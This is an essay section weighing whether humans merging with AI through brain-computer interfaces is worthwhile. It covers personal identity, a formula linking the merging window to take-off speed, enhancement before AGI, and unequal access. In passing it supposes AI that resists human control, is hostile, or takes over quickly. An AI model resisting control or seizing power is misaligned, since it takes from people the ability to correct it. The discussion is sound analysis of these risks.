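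### Would she still be the same person?

Even a safe merge that worked perfectly might not let a person survive as herself, which is presumably what she wanted. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that she would. *Artificial You* (2019) describes an upload that leaves the original person alive. The upload has all her memories and is sure that it is her, but the two will go on to lead different lives, so they can't both be the same person, and the one still in her original body has the better claim to be her. If the scan had killed her, it is hard to see how her death could have turned the copy into her. Schneider has the same worry about enhancement, because someone who replaced enough of her mind with better parts might cease to exist without noticing.

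In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes the best case that a person could survive having her brain gradually replaced with artificial parts. At each step she keeps talking and reasoning as before, because the new parts send the same signals as the old ones. If her consciousness were fading, she would have to be badly wrong about her own experience while thinking clearly about everything else, which Chalmers finds implausible. So she probably stays conscious throughout. And if she remains the same person through each step, she is still the same person after the last one.

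Schneider could object that nobody knows whether artificial parts can support consciousness, and she would want evidence before anyone had the operation. She could also object that the chain of steps faces the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement still looks stronger than any argument offered for a sudden upload, because there are never two candidates for being the original person.

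However, Chalmers's reasoning covers only parts that do the same job as the ones they replace, and people who want to merge to keep up with AI want parts that do a much better job. With each upgrade she would have thoughts that her old brain could never have had, and his reasoning no longer guarantees that they are hers. Speed is the exception, because once every part was artificial, engineers might run the whole brain 50 times as fast without changing how it works. She would process 500 bits per second instead of 10 and have the same ideas sooner.

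## How does the speed of take-off change the value of merging?

People give three main reasons for wanting to merge with machines. They hope it will keep them useful enough to compete with AI and earn a living, keep people in control of AI, and bring personal benefits such as better health, new experiences and a longer life. The speed of take-off matters a great deal for usefulness and control, but much less for the personal benefits.

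### What merging has to beat

An accountant can already hand over much of her work to an AI assistant by typing, so an implant would have to improve on that. If she mainly wants an income, a government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone a share.

Some ways of keeping control of AI don't require surgery. Researchers can learn to inspect what happens inside an AI, and governments can make companies slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the work over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The group argues that this would make it easier to keep control of AI, give governments time to make policy, and reduce job losses and the concentration of power. These are most of the benefits people hope to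 get from merging, and the delay would also protect people without implants. But the two governments would have to agree to it, and each would have to verify that the other was complying.

The personal benefits of merging have little to do with competing against AI. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) points out that many people who can think clearly but can't speak or move describe their condition as a kind of imprisonment, so a device that lets them talk is an enormous gain. Deep brain stimulators that respond to the patient's brain signals can also control movement disorders with fewer side effects than stimulators with fixed settings. A superintelligence in a data centre wouldn't make either device less valuable to the patient, but a better medicine might. A drug that cured ALS, for example, would help a patient more than any speech implant.

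### The window for merging

Merging can keep people useful or in control mainly after the merging lag ends, when healthy people can first merge, and before superintelligence arrives. Once it does, a person would add very little to the machine's thinking and probably couldn't control an AI that resisted.

If the take-off lasts *T* years and the merging lag lasts *L* years, the window is

$$W = \max(0,\; T - L), \qquad L = \frac{10}{s} + 4$$

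The lag is the same as in the earlier illustration, with ten years of research, which AI makes *s* times as fast, and four years of trials, which AI can't shorten. The three cases that follow are also illustrations, since nobody knows the real numbers.

In a one-year take-off with research ten times as fast, the lag is five years, so merging arrives four years after superintelligence. In a five-year take-off with research five times as fast, the lag is six years, so merging arrives one year after it. In a 15-year take-off with research only three times as fast, the lag is about seven years and four months. That leaves a window of nearly eight years before superintelligence, even though research is slowest in this scenario.

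If the take-off lasts four years or less, no speed-up in research can give people time to merge before it ends, because the trials alone take four years. If it lasts five years, research must go more than ten times as fast to give them any time, and even infinitely fast research would give them only one year.

Work that people finish before AGI can change this. If they complete *r* years of the research and *q* years of the trials, the lag falls to

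$$L = \frac{10-r}{s} + (4-q)$$

| Work finished before AGI | One-year take-off, research 10 times as fast | Five-year take-off, research 5 times as fast | 15-year take-off, research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No window (4 years late) | No window (1 year late) | 7.7 years |
| Five years of research | No window (3.5 years late) | No window (arrives with superintelligence) | 9.3 years |
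| All ten years of research | No window (3 years late) | 1 year | 11 years |
| All the research and two years of trials | No window (1 year late) | 3 years | 13 years |
| All the research and trials | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |

In the one-year take-off, there is a window for merging only if people have finished all the research and more than three years of trials by the time AGI arrives.

The date of AGI therefore matters as much as the length of the take-off. At today's pace, developing an implant for merging would take 14 years, until about the end of 2040. If AGI arrives in 2029, people will have done only about three years of the research. If it arrives in 2050, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the implant will have been ready for about ten years, so merging would be available before even a very fast take-off. This assumes that people are working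 on such an implant now. Most BCI companies are building medical devices that read from a small part of the brain, so the 14 years may not have begun.

Even inside the window, merging might not be worth much, because AGI by definition matches the top experts. In *AI 2040*, companies pause at roughly that level in the mid-2030s, and by 2036 or 2037, about three years before superintelligence, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. The window in that scenario would also be short. If AGI arrives in 2035 after nine years of steady work on an implant, and AI then makes research ten times as fast, the lag is 4.1 years and the window lasts about eleven months.

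The technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) made a similar comparison with his own guesses in *We have to Upgrade*. He expected AGI in three or four years and people to lose control two or three years later, about six years from when he wrote. He put a major upgrade to the human mind about 15 years away, so people would lose control about nine years before they could upgrade. McCaleb wanted more people to work on BCIs to shorten the wait.

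A commenter who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI safety agreed with much of this but thought delaying AI would be easier than speeding up enhancement research. The formula gives his view some support. Once a window is open, each extra year of take-off lengthens it by a full year, while raising the research speed-up from 10 to 100 adds less than a year in total.

### Room to merge in a slow take-off

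The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that the world had already entered a slow take-off, and that this made merging both possible and necessary. He expected training to become too expensive for most companies. Rivals would then catch up with the leaders, and no single AI would take over.

People would instead face huge populations of competing AI agents. An agent can copy itself almost instantly and swap pieces of software with others, much as bacteria swap genes, while people take decades to raise a child. Millidge thought AI would gradually push people out of the economy under these conditions, even if no AI tried to kill anyone.

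Millidge thought brain-computer interfaces could work within a few decades and that connecting brains to AI would then be surprisingly easy. A neural network represents an idea as a long list of numbers, and in his view the brain's patterns of activity have a similar structure, so a fairly simple conversion could translate between the two. He saw getting enough channels into the brain as the main obstacle. If he is right, people could share thoughts without words, borrow skills from a network that already has them, and eventually form linked minds made of many brains and machines.

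His reasons for expecting a slow take-off look weaker now, because companies kept paying for larger machines and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. He was right that several companies would stay close together, which matters for his argument about competition. But "a few decades" of work is longer than even the 15-year take-off, so merging would come too late unless AI shortened that work a great deal. Nobody has shown that a simple conversion works for abstract thoughts.

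Merging also wouldn't end the competition that worries Millidge. He admits that enhanced people would compete with everyone else, and that ordinary humans might lose to their own enhanced descendants instead of to AI. He proposes that merged humans work together to stop populations of AI agents from evolving out of control. People without implants could adopt the same policy, so merging would help only if it made people better at enforcing it.

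Brains would also stay slow. During the nearly eight-year window in the illustration, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does about 380 years of thinking. An implant might improve what a person thinks about, but it wouldn't make her neurons fire 50 times as fast. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) says that engineers could run an emulated brain 100 times as fast, copy it and adjust it, but basically can't do this with any system that includes living neurons. He therefore doubts that enhanced biological brains could stay ahead of AI unless someone stopped people from building much more capable systems. He is more open to enhanced people helping to solve problems along the way.

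The speed objection is a bit too strong, however. If thinking 50 times as fast let AI do research 50 times as fast, the take-off would be unlikely to last 15 years. In a slow take-off, something else must be holding AI back, such as the time experiments take, a shortage of chips, or the law. Machines would have to wait for these things just as people do, so a merged person could stay relevant for longer than her thinking speed suggests, mostly in decisions that nobody has to make quickly.

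### Enhancing people before AGI

Some writers want enhanced humans to arrive before AGI, so that humans never have to catch up with it. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes methods including brain implants, emulated brains, genetically engineered brains and software that roughly copies the brain's design. The post presents this approach as a way to avoid the alignment problem, the task of getting AI to pursue the aims people want it to. It says the approach is more likely to succeed if progress towards AGI is slow and smooth, because AI that is better than GPT-4 but not yet general could speed up the science.

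The world has since had years of AI better than GPT-4, while BCIs still mostly restore movement and speech. One commenter thought that neither mind uploading nor a BCI good enough to extend the brain was likely to come before AGI, and called this the general consensus. The claim that merging would avoid the alignment problem also seems too strong. Software that only roughly copies a brain isn't any particular person, so nobody could assume it had a decent person's values. An enhanced human would at least start out with human values, but could still misuse her new abilities.

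Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, says in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) that enhancing many people before AGI could help with alignment, but he doesn't expect much enhancement in time. He thinks the available methods wouldn't let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. Companies would keep improving the AI while the human brain stayed much the same, until the combined system of human and AI was basically an AI. He also thinks it would be hard to make adults much smarter, because many of the differences in people's abilities come from early brain development.

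The benefit would therefore have to come from better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Shulman suggests, for example, that BCIs might let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty. If that worked, a short period of enhancement before AGI could be worth more than several years of trying to keep up afterwards. But checking whether a leader is lying requires only a device that reads from the brain, so the leaders wouldn't have to merge with machines.

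Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the AI companies must stop first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hope for researchers a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Without being superintelligent themselves, such people might reliably notice when they were fooling themselves, and so know whether a plan for aligning superintelligence would work.

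But many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they could win a six-year race against AI companies. On this view, people need a halt that lasts until the researchers have finished, not just a slower take-off. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly have biotechnology in mind, and they are unsure whether it will work. Some options would require a very long halt. If scientists altered an embryo in 2030, the child would be ready to work as a researcher in about 2055.

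People who have planned for a slow transition agree little about enhancement, as the online discussion of *AI 2040* shows. A commenter asked why the scenario included so little about companies such as Neuralink, given ten extra years and powerful AI. One of its writers replied that he didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, while another conceded that they might deserve a bigger role. A third person now thought his earlier argument that gene editing could make adults much cleverer had been far too optimistic.

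In the same discussion, a critic of the AI Futures Project argued that if average intelligence were three standard deviations higher, people would see options that nobody can see today. The writer thought such a rise was almost impossible within 30 years, since the first enhanced children would have to grow up before most people accepted the technology. He also worried that enhanced people would race to build superintelligence, and do it faster because they were smarter. The critic expected most of them to see the danger and try to stop the others. That is possible, but many of the people building frontier AI today are already very intelligent, and they are racing anyway.

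### Would a fast take-off bring merging sooner?

A fast take-off could bring merging sooner even though it leaves no window. If AGI arrives in 2030, the implant arrives in 2035 in the illustration with the fastest take-off, and in 2036 and 2037 in the other two. Someone who wants to merge for her health or to live longer should therefore prefer a fast take-off, as long as the AI is safe. The difference is only about two years because trials take four years in every case.

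Emulation could make a bigger difference. Shulman expects advanced AGI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, and he thinks emulation would probably be far more powerful than a BCI. Engineers could gradually enhance an emulated person until she was superintelligent too, so she might catch up with AI well after the window had closed. But she would need a superintelligence's help, so emulation is no defence against one that is unwilling to give it.

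A slow take-off gives people more time to merge, but also more time to manage without merging. Researchers can test each generation of AI before companies build the next. Governments can decide who owns the machines and how people without jobs will live. If all this goes well, merging would add little to people's usefulness or control. And if governments have deliberately slowed AI down, as *AI 2040* recommends, they already have much of the control that merging was supposed to provide.

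Merging would matter most if take-off were slow and institutions failed. Suppose companies kept handing decisions to AI because any company that waited for a human fell behind its rivals. Managers who had merged with machines might understand more of those decisions and lose control more slowly. But a government too weak to regulate those companies would probably also struggle to ensure that implants were safe.

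### Four possible futures

Speed isn't the only thing that determines what merging is worth. It also matters whether the AI serves human aims, meaning the aims of people in general. An AI that faithfully obeyed one dictator wouldn't qualify. Combining the two questions gives four possible futures:

| Future | Keeping people useful | Keeping people in control | Personal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off, AI serves human aims | Almost nothing, because merging comes too late | Little, because AI already does what people want | Large, and available soonest |
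| Fast take-off, AI doesn't serve human aims | Nothing | Nothing, unless people merged before AGI | Only what the AI allows |
| Slow take-off, AI serves human aims | Some, for a few years | Some, if merging helps people explain what they want | Large, but a little later |
| Slow take-off, AI doesn't serve human aims | Some, while AI still needs people | Possibly the most, but with the greatest danger | Large, for as long as people stay in control |

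In a fast take-off with helpful AI, people would have little practical need to merge. They might still want to because they were curious, ill, or eager to understand the world that superintelligence was building. They would also have time to wait for a safe device.

If take-off is fast and the AI is hostile or indifferent, implants that make merging possible five years after AGI will come too late to matter. Earlier work on them could help only if it were nearly finished when AGI arrived. For someone who expects this future, slowing AI down or making it safe is a much better use of effort than building a better implant.

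In a slow take-off with helpful AI, merging would have to compete with very good ordinary tools. Such an AI can learn what its user means by a vague instruction, so she would lose little by using a screen instead of merging.

The case for merging as a means of control is strongest if take-off is slow and the AI doesn't serve human aims. The AI would be dangerous but not yet able to overpower everyone, so people would have time to notice the problem and correct it. If merging helped them notice a year earlier, that could determine whether they corrected it in time. But the dangerous AI might be the one connected to their brains. They could avoid this by connecting only to simpler software they trusted, but they would then give up much of the extra ability that made merging attractive.

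Merging has large personal benefits in every future except one where an unhelpful AI takes over quickly. Health is therefore the safest reason to support BCI research today, because it doesn't depend on guessing the take-off speed correctly.

### If only some people merge

Even a long window might be too short for most people to merge. Suppose that 1,000 surgical robots each implant ten people a day, 300 days a year. They would treat three million people a year, or 24 million in eight years, which is about 0.3 percent of the world's population. If the number of robots doubled every year, the eight-year total would be 765 million, still only about 9 percent. Ordinary AI software can spread far faster because nobody needs an operation to use it.

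People who merged early could gain at the expense of everyone else. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, which go to the most productive applicants. If nobody has an implant and they are all equally productive, each has a 10 percent chance. If ten of them merge and become better workers, they take all ten jobs, and the other 90 have a strong reason to merge too. Once all 100 have had brain surgery, each person's chance is back to 10 percent, though the employer gets better work and customers may benefit.

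A fast take-off would leave little time for this kind of pressure to build, because AI would probably take the ten jobs before anyone could get an implant. In a slow take-off, the pressure could last for years. Governments could reduce it by forbidding employers to ask about implants, though employers would still see who worked faster. Governments could also pay for everyone's implant, but that wouldn't help someone who didn't want one. A generous income for people without jobs would help more, because they could then refuse the surgery without becoming poor.

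Health is different, because one patient who regains her speech doesn't make it harder for anyone else to talk. Unequal access would still be unfair to patients who couldn't afford the device, but they wouldn't be worse off than before it existed. Longer life for some could leave others worse off, though, since people who lived much longer could pile up wealth and hold on to powerful positions.

The inequality is most serious when the aim is control. If 9 percent of people merge and gain control of AI as a result, the other 91 percent have to hope that the minority will look after them. Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab by enhanced researchers seriously, but think it is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. A company that sold implants to whoever could pay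 first wouldn't meet any of those conditions.
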